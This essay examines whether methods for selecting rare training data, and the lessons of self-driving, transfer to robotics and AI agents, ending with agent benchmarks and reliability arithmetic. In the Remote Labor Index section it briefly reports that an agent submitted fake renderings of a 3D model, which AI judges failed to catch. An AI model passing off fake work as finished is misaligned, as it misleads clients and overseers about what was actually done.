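One part of Recap, the human takeovers, did move from cars to robot arms. The takeovers follow a method called human-gated DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019 after testing it on a driving task in simulation and with a real car. A human expert takes control when the learner is heading for trouble, and the learner trains on the corrections. But Amin and colleagues did not compare Recap with and without takeovers on the same task, and the shirt-collar result did not depend on the takeovers.

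### Pruning images and filtering text

Image researchers have studied how much of a dataset a model can do without. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) shows in theory that discarding the right examples can make error fall much faster as a dataset grows, in the best case exponentially rather than as a power law. In that case, if adding a million well-chosen examples halves the error, adding another million halves it again.

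Reaching that rate requires a reliable way to rank examples by how much a model learns from them. According to the theory, developers should keep the hard examples if they have plenty of data and the easy ones if they have little. In experiments on three image datasets, including ImageNet, error did fall faster than a power law.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about methods that score each example and keep the best. It argues that these methods are generally unsuited to keeping 30% of the data or less, where the gains should in theory be largest. In its experiments, performance dropped sharply at that level of pruning.

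The robot trials kept even less and still succeeded, but their models also learned from data outside the selection. The final models in *DataMIL* started from a network already trained on robot data, and they also trained directly on the new task. Hejna and colleagues also added a few demonstrations from their own robots, and their method set how much to take from each dataset instead of ranking individual examples.

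Hejna and colleagues also tried an image-pruning method from *Beyond neural scaling laws* on robot data. It groups similar images and discards those nearest the centre of each group, which should leave a more varied set. The method did poorly, and the researchers think this is because the network that described the images had been trained on too few similar ones, so the groups did not reflect real variety. The images also don't record how the robot moved, which is what the model has to learn.

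Developers of language models now routinely select their training data. In *Kuration SDK*, Desai, Song and colleagues (2026) credit much of the progress in language models to careful work on training data, including pipelines that filter web pages and remove duplicates before training. Hejna and colleagues list further steps, such as selecting text by language and removing abusive text.

Li, Fang and colleagues tested filters systematically in *DataComp-LM* (2024), where competitors choose text from a common pool and train a model on it with a fixed recipe. The best results came from a small classifier trained to recognise pages that resemble good answers to questions. The researchers kept roughly the top tenth of pages by its score.

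That filter scores pages on their quality, regardless of how rare their information is. A clear explanation of a common topic scores well, while the only page about an obscure village may score badly because it is a list of names. Filtering could therefore make rare facts even rarer, and better average scores on general knowledge tests don't show that it helps with them.

### When choosing did no better than chance

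In *active learning*, a model helps choose which examples people label next, often the ones it is least certain about. On simple tasks such as sorting articles by topic, this has cut the number of labels needed tenfold. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested it on a harder task, answering questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of active learning methods did no better than choosing examples at random.

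The researchers traced the problem to groups of examples that the methods tended to select but the models could not learn. Some questions asked about text in the picture, which the models could not read. Others required knowledge from outside the picture. A model stays uncertain about such questions however many it is trained on, so a method that selects examples by uncertainty keeps sending more of them to the annotators.

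Suppose a company can pay for 1,000 labels. A random sample would include 200 questions that the model can't learn, while the active learning method would pick 700 of them. The company would then get 300 useful labels instead of 800, and each would have to teach the model almost three times as much to match the random sample. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed such questions from the pool, active learning became much more efficient. Results in Waymo's detector trial improved in a similar way once the researchers stopped choosing barely visible vehicles.

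Desai and colleagues at AIntropy AI, a company that builds data-curation tools, had similar trouble with a video game. Their models generate each frame of the shooting game Counter-Strike from the previous frames and the player's key presses, so a person can play the generated game. After a few seconds, the player may suddenly appear in another part of the map or walk through a parked car.

The researchers blamed the training data. Skilled players rarely walk into walls, so the recordings contain few long collisions, just as recordings of good drivers contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. They tried four ways of choosing what to train on:

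| What the selection favoured | Effect on how well the game played |
| --- | --- |
| Even coverage of speeds, aiming movements and key presses | No change |
| Unusually fast movement | No change |
| Collisions | No change |
| Key presses followed by large movements on the screen | Improved |

The successful strategy came from comparing two sets of recordings. A model trained on recordings of an older version of the game was easier to control, and each key press in those recordings moved the picture 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as in the newer ones. Larger movements probably make it easier for a model to learn what each key does. If so, the newer model's main problem was with ordinary key presses, and adding rare events could not fix it.

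The evidence for this improvement is weak. The researchers judged the game themselves and knew which model they were playing. They had not finished measuring the successful model or settled the details of its training. They also had not checked whether any other extra training would have helped, or compared the selections with random samples of the same size.

The failures are a little better documented. After 60 extra rounds of training on fast movements, the model's pictures were about as accurate as those of the original model after 60 extra rounds on ordinary data. Selecting data to favour collisions improved one measure of video quality, but the player could still walk through objects.

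### Medical scans and climate models

Medical images are expensive to label because specialists have to do it. Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025), in *nnActive*, tested active learning on three-dimensional scans in which the model outlines organs or other structures. Every method they tried beat ordinary random sampling, but none reliably beat a slightly improved version that ensured some of the randomly chosen regions contained the structures of interest.

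Most of a scan is background, so a random sample wastes many labels on it. A hospital could get much of the benefit of active learning from a simple rule that samples less background. The same may be true in driving. A complicated method for finding rare pedestrians should have to beat a random sample of scenes with pedestrians, not just a random sample of road.

Climate researchers face a different problem, since their models can produce extreme events but take a long time to do so. Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2018), in *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models using a large deviation algorithm*, ran many simulations side by side. At regular intervals they stopped those that were staying cool and made slightly altered copies of those that were heating up. They corrected for having favoured hot simulations, much as the Michigan group corrected for its dangerous traffic. The method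 was more than a hundred times as computationally efficient as ordinary simulation at sampling extreme heatwaves.

That trial compares its method with an ordinary baseline on an equal budget and reports results on rare events, but the method came from statistical physics. The trial also measures how well researchers can sample heatwaves, not how well an AI model learns from them. To fully test the retraining that Hassanzadeh's group described, researchers would train one AI weather model on simulated extremes and another on the same number of ordinary simulations, then test both on record-breaking storms.

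### Where the methods came from

The table compares the main trials with the standard for transfer. "Equal data" refers only to the final training and doesn't count the resources used to choose the examples.

| Trial | Origin of the method | Equal data | Random baseline | Result on rare or unfamiliar cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hejna and colleagues | Language models | Yes | Yes | Better with new objects and positions |
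| Sima and colleagues | Language models | Yes | Yes | Better on small groups of tasks |
| Dass and colleagues | Images and language | Yes | Yes | Better on new tasks |
| Amin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, with takeovers from driving | No | No | One targeted fault mostly removed |
| Karamcheti and colleagues | General active learning | Yes | Yes | No gain overall |
| Desai and colleagues | Several | No | No | No gain from favouring fast movement or collisions |

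The three strongest positive results all brought methods from language or image research into robotics. They show that an algorithm for choosing data can work in a very different field if researchers adapt it, but not that driving companies' own methods would work in robotics. Robot makers may still learn from driving companies' habits, but they have better evidence for borrowing algorithms from language researchers.

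### When selecting rare data helps

The successes and failures differ in ways that a developer can check before paying for a search.

The labels have to be mostly right, because a mislabelled example looks unusual, and they need to be more accurate when a developer keeps a smaller share of the hardest examples. Suppose 1% of a million pictures have the wrong label, and all of those rank among the hardest. A tenth of the pictures kept are mislabelled if the developer keeps the hardest 10%, and half are if the developer keeps the hardest 2%.

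The model must also be able to learn the selected cases. High error alone doesn't show that it can, as the questions about unreadable text demonstrated. One check is to compare the model's error with a reference model's, though this fails if the reference model is also poor. A more direct check is to label a few hundred of the selected cases, train on half and see whether the error on the other half falls.

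A large pool matters because a search can only find what someone has recorded. To collect 200 examples of something that appears once in 100,000 recordings, a developer needs about 20 million recordings. A driving company may have that many, but a hospital with 50,000 scans would probably have no examples of something that rare and would do better to share data with other hospitals.

The pool also has to be larger than the developer can use. If a model can train on everything and fit it well, selecting a subset helps little, as with the full Bridge collection. Selection is most valuable when labels, storage or computation are scarce.

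The examples found should differ from one another. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, point out that the few pictures of a rare class often share a background, such as open sea behind every speedboat, which then becomes a shortcut for recognising the class. Adding two hundred pictures of speedboats from one harbour would not solve that problem. They compared a network trained on 100 evenly represented classes with one trained on a version of the data in which some of those classes were rare. The two networks relied on similar parts of each picture for the common classes but on much less similar parts for the rare ones, which fits the idea that scarcity encourages shortcuts.

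Finally, the test has to contain enough rare cases to reveal an improvement. Suppose better data raise accuracy from 50% to 90% on the rarest 1% of cases, but lower it from 98% to 97.5% on the rest. Overall accuracy falls by about 0.1 points, so a developer who looks only at the average would reject the new model. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

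## What practitioners argue about applying the lessons of driving

Nobody has yet shown that a driving company's own method for choosing data works in another field, so the argument that the lessons of driving apply elsewhere relies largely on the judgement of people who have built or regulated these systems. They have seen failures that outsiders haven't, but most of them also have a company, a former employer or a policy to defend, and most of their claims about other fields are untested.

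### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a faultless Waymo demonstration drive around Palo Alto in about 2014 had convinced him that the technology was nearly ready. He explained the long wait that followed as a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. He estimated that Tesla got through roughly two or three nines in his five years there.

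Karpathy expects the same wherever mistakes can do serious harm, including in production software, where one fault can expose millions of people's personal data. Patel objected that driving companies had spent much of that time on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Moving AI into a new field might then be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubted that existing models give developers so much of what they need, though he agreed that software spreads much faster than anything physical.

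He told Patel that he considers Tesla's approach more scalable than Waymo's, so his comparisons of the two companies deserve some caution. His claim about nines favours neither company, but it is a charitable explanation for why Tesla's cars still needed a driver to supervise them when he left.

### What one more nine costs

Karpathy doesn't say whether the percentages are based on miles, trips or some other unit. Patel's figure for human drivers is one mistake every 400,000 miles, which is between five and six nines per mile, or just under five per five-mile trip. If we count deaths instead of mistakes, American drivers have about eight nines per mile.

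The unit changes how many nines a car needs, but under a power law it doesn't change the price of the next one. If error falls as the amount of data to the power −a, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times as much data:

| Exponent a | Data for one more nine | Data for three more nines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10³⁰ times |
| 0.28 | 3,700 times | 52 billion times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |

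Mobileye's researchers used the first exponent and the Chinchilla study of language models found the second, but neither exponent describes how often a car fails. Both also fit Karpathy's recollection badly. With an exponent of 0.28, gaining two nines would take 14 million times as much data, and Tesla can't have increased its data that much in five years. If his count of nines is about right, most of the progress must have come from better models, better labels and better-chosen examples.

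His claim is more plausible as a statement about engineers' work. Suppose each round of finding and fixing faults removes a fifth of the remaining failures. Ten rounds then remove about 89% of them, so each nine takes roughly ten rounds, whatever the starting failure rate. But engineers need failures to study. A fleet that fails once per 1,000 miles produces 100 failures in 100,000 miles, while one that fails once per million miles must drive 100 million miles to produce as many. So even if the number of rounds per nine stays constant, the driving needed for each round grows tenfold with every nine unless a simulator can supply the failures.

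Long tasks also need more nines. If a task fails whenever any one of its steps fails, and the steps fail independently, the chance of finishing it is the success rate per step multiplied by itself once for every step:

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A system needs one more nine of reliability per step (99.9% instead of 99%, for example) to complete a hundred steps as reliably as it completes ten. Karpathy's argument therefore looks stronger for household robots and software agents than for cars, but this calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail.

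### Mistakes that a robot can correct

Sergey Levine rejects that assumption for much of robotics. Levine, a UC Berkeley professor, co-founded Physical Intelligence, the company behind the Recap method, so he has a commercial interest in robots spreading faster than robotaxis did. He explained his reasons to Patel in September 2025, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*.

One reason is that a robot can often correct a mistake and learn from it. Levine points out that parents wouldn't let a teenager learn to drive alone but might let a child try washing the dishes. If a robot gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, its reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. Its chance of completing a 100-step task then rises from 37% to 90%, even though its first attempts are no better.

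This depends on noticing the error. A badly folded shirt is easy to see, and Physical Intelligence's robots did improve by practising on their own failures. Levine contrasts this with an AI assistant's wrong answer, which the person who asked may never discover. Repair also doesn't help with a dropped glass or a pan of hot oil. Levine accepts that some handling tasks are safety-critical, and for those he relies on robots having common sense, meaning they can foresee a bad outcome without experiencing it.

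Levine thinks developers had a much better starting point in 2025 than in 2009, when Google began its self-driving project. For driving, he names perception as the main difference, because the systems of 2009 worked well in demonstrations but failed to generalise. Common sense has also improved. A current model trained on images and text can predict what might happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign, which no car could do in 2009. He also reports that robots sometimes combine skills in ways nobody planned. One robot accidentally picked up two T-shirts and threw the second back into the bin, and it did so again whenever the researchers repeated the situation.

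Waymo's experience suggests a limit to this. Waymo uses a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, but describes such models as too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space without help. The hand-signal recall shows that its cars can still mishandle such scenes. Prior knowledge probably makes the early nines of reliability much easier to reach, but it is less clear whether it helps as much with the later ones.

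Levine's other reason is that a company can widen a robot's scope gradually. It can start with a robot that only makes coffee and later let it run the whole coffee shop, with people helping at first. Developers of self-driving cars can also start somewhere easy, as Waymo did with mapped city streets, but even the easiest public road has pedestrians.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, also at Berkeley, agrees with Levine that robots should start with narrow, useful jobs, but expects general-purpose robots to take much longer. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data that trained today's vision-language models. The largest robot dataset reported by then contained about one year of recordings. He writes that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose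 robot is 100,000 years away.

The first number is about right. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 90,000 years to read them.

The waiting time is right only if robots keep producing one year of data per year. A thousand robots recording around the clock would collect the same amount in a century, and 100,000 would collect it in a year. The comparison also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of folding towels, though nobody knows how much robot data a general-purpose robot requires. Another thousand hours of folding the same towel may help very little, since new places and objects mattered more than repetition in the trials with real robots.

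Levine estimated a far smaller gap than Goldberg's factor of 100,000. He told Patel that Physical Intelligence's data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text. The two estimates count different things, and Levine called his own comparison very hard to make. He would rather ask how much data a robot needs before it can do paid work, because the work then produces more data.

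Goldberg wants to reach that point by combining learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as explicit geometry, motion planning and separately tested modules. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages. He co-founded Ambi, so he is recommending his own company's method, and his account of Waymo relies on what others have told him.

Waymo's description of its system partly supports his view. An independent layer on the car checks each path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. But the company also says it moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models so that the system would learn what matters from data instead of relying on engineers' brittle assumptions. The checks also have gaps, as the school-bus and freeway recalls show.

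Ambi's figures show why package sorting was a good place to start. Goldberg reports 22 years of robot data from more than 100 million packages over four years, or about seven seconds per package, and says the machines drop a package a few times an hour. If that means three drops an hour for each machine, they fail about once in 170 packages, a success rate of 99.4%. Two nines are enough for a business when a failure means someone picks up a box, but a taxi that failed three times an hour would need rescuing dozens of times a day.

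### Bodies, contact and simulation

A driving company can collect useful data from any car with the right sensors, because the car records how a human driver steers and brakes, which shows the correct action. Robot developers have no similar supply of data. Goldberg notes that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but recovering exact finger movements from flat images remains very hard. Factories run thousands of robots but save little of the data, partly because a welding arm repeats the same movement all day.

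Robots also vary more in build than cars do. Nearly every car steers with its front wheels, accelerates and brakes, so data recorded on one car model is useful for another. Robot arms differ in their joints, reach and grippers, so a movement that lifts a cup with one arm may miss it with another.

The deepest difference between driving and using a robot hand is that the hand has to touch things to do its work, whereas a car should touch only the road. Goldberg explains that the outcome of a grasp depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with the microscopic texture of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulators model flying, walking and even backflips well, but they model grasping badly, so robots that succeed in simulation often fail with real objects. Robot hands therefore lack a simulator as reliable as simulated traffic,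 which is one of the strongest tools in driving.

Levine is also cautious about simulation, for a more general reason. A robot can use a simulator to rehearse and to compare possible actions, but it can't learn anything about the world that didn't come from the simulator's makers or the data behind it. He expects simulation to become more useful once a model has learned enough from real experience to identify which parts of a simulation are reliable.

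Some engineers have already moved from self-driving to other fields where they expect its lessons to apply. Boris Sofman, who led Waymo's work on self-driving lorries, later co-founded Bedrock Robotics, which automates excavators and other construction machines. His choice fits these arguments. An excavator moves slowly, can stop without blocking a street, and works on a site that its owner can fence off. Detecting people and planning a route are also close to the problems of driving. Digging is a different problem, because the bucket has to push through soil that behaves differently from one metre to the next. Sofman's decision is evidence that an informed person expects the lessons to transfer, but his company also gives him a reason to sound confident.

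### What driving failures say about other AI

Missy Cummings urged the US Senate to regulate AI in vehicles in 2016 and became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021. She draws on this regulatory experience to argue for stronger oversight in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She starts from the idea that self-driving software and large language models should share weaknesses because both make statistical guesses from past data.

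Cummings's advice about maintenance has the most support from other fields. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the true position. Better sensors don't help when the software discards their data in this way. Cummings presents the crash as a warning about fleets that move to cities with different buses. Hospitals face the same problem when their patients or treatment practices change, as the history of Epic's sepsis model shows.

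She also argues that stopping when uncertain is not always safe. About 20 Cruise cars once lost their connection to the remote-operations centre and caused a large traffic jam, and such a jam can delay an ambulance. Each field needs its own plan for what a system should do in uncertain cases. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a sepsis alarm that stays silent when its prediction is uncertain may leave a patient untreated.

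Her predictions about language models have been less accurate. She wrote that they would struggle with basic operations whenever the world didn't match their training data, and that they couldn't learn about something new until it was common enough to enter the dataset. Models can now read about a new event while answering a question, and in 2026 they proved theorems that no dataset contained. Her claim that they can't tell whether their own estimates are good enough has better support. Controlled experiments have since shown that a strong shortcut can make a language model confident in a wrong answer.

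Cummings also doubted that replacing human drivers would make roads safer, because coding errors would replace driving errors. Waymo's record of about 82% fewer injury crashes is evidence against this, but only for one company's cars on city streets. Her essay also covers driver-assistance systems, which Waymo's figures don't measure.

### Forecasts and events

Several of these people made predictions that can now be tested. Karpathy said in October 2025 that self-driving was "nowhere near done" and that Waymo had very few cars. The number of vehicles covered by Waymo's recalls grew by less than half between December 2025 and November 2026, and by then California had barred its driverless cars from freeways. Both facts fit his view that progress is slow and patchy, but the service is no longer minimal, since it gives 1.5 million driverless rides a month in one state.

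Levine hoped that a robot would be doing useful work for real customers within one or two years, or by September 2027 at the latest. His median estimate for a robot that can run a household by itself was five years, or 2030. It is too early to judge either forecast. The Robot Report describes his optimism as part of a wider disagreement among roboticists. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA expect humanoid robots to do factory work or even surgery within a few years, while Goldberg and others disagree.

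Software agents have progressed much faster. In the same interview, Karpathy compared coding agents to elementary-school pupils with perfect memories. The research organisation METR measures such agents by their *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

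Even METR's own staff have found the time horizon hard to forecast. In January, Cotra (2026) predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, a new model had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure was close to her original estimate, though METR had by then moved to harder tasks. The pace of improvement is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible kind of error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

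Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose even more steeply. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animations, that took people a median of 11.5 hours. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a best score of 41.3%.

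Part of the July improvement came from a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs. That supports Levine's point about correction in a field other than his own. But AI can't yet do all the checking. When the index's makers tried AI judges in place of people, the judges overrated one model's success nearly threefold. In one project, the agent had submitted fake renderings of a 3D model, and a judge could tell they were fake only by opening the 3D model.

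### Average success and high reliability

These gains are small when measured in nines, where each nine is a tenfold fall in the failure rate. The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold, but its failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, or about a fifth of a nine. The agents have yet to reach the first nine, which is a 90% success rate.

METR's figures at a stricter threshold show how quickly the horizon shrinks. For GPT-5 it was 25 minutes at 80% success, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. Extending GPT-5's curve with the same assumption gives:

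| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Each further nine of reliability divides the task length by about 17, which is roughly four doublings. If every horizon doubled each 3.6 months, tasks of a given length would gain a nine about every 15 months, consistent with the constant effort per nine that Karpathy described. The interval depends on the shape of the curve relating success to task length. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%. With a curve that flat, a nine would take about 21 months.

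No one has checked whether the curve has the same shape at such high success rates. Showing that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and Cotra points out that METR has few very long tasks.

Agents also do less well on everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents. Drawing on it, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with estimates derived from METR's data. Naam's ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes inside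 OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

Naam acknowledges two objections. Anthropic's agents, which his data mostly leave out, may be well ahead, and some real tasks may be impossible. The second objection could matter a great deal, because if 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to score 80% overall.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work and scored each result against a list of requirements. The leading models met 65% of them on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Both results can be true because the chance of failing at least one requirement grows with the number of requirements, just as the chance of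 an error grows with the number of steps in a long task. If a piece of work had ten independent requirements and a model met each of them 65% of the time, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts.

Fast gains in average success therefore don't show whether high reliability will come quickly. They do weaken the view that AI must repeat the long history of self-driving before it becomes useful, because a client can reject a bad animation without suffering the kind of harm a crash causes.

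An average also doesn't show which projects an agent can complete reliably, which is what a user most needs to know. An agent that completes 41% of projects might succeed at the same ones every time, in which case a company could hand over projects like those with little checking, much as Levine proposes for robots. Or it might have a 41% chance at every project, and someone would have to check each result. Developers could find out by running the same projects many times and publishing the success rate for each.
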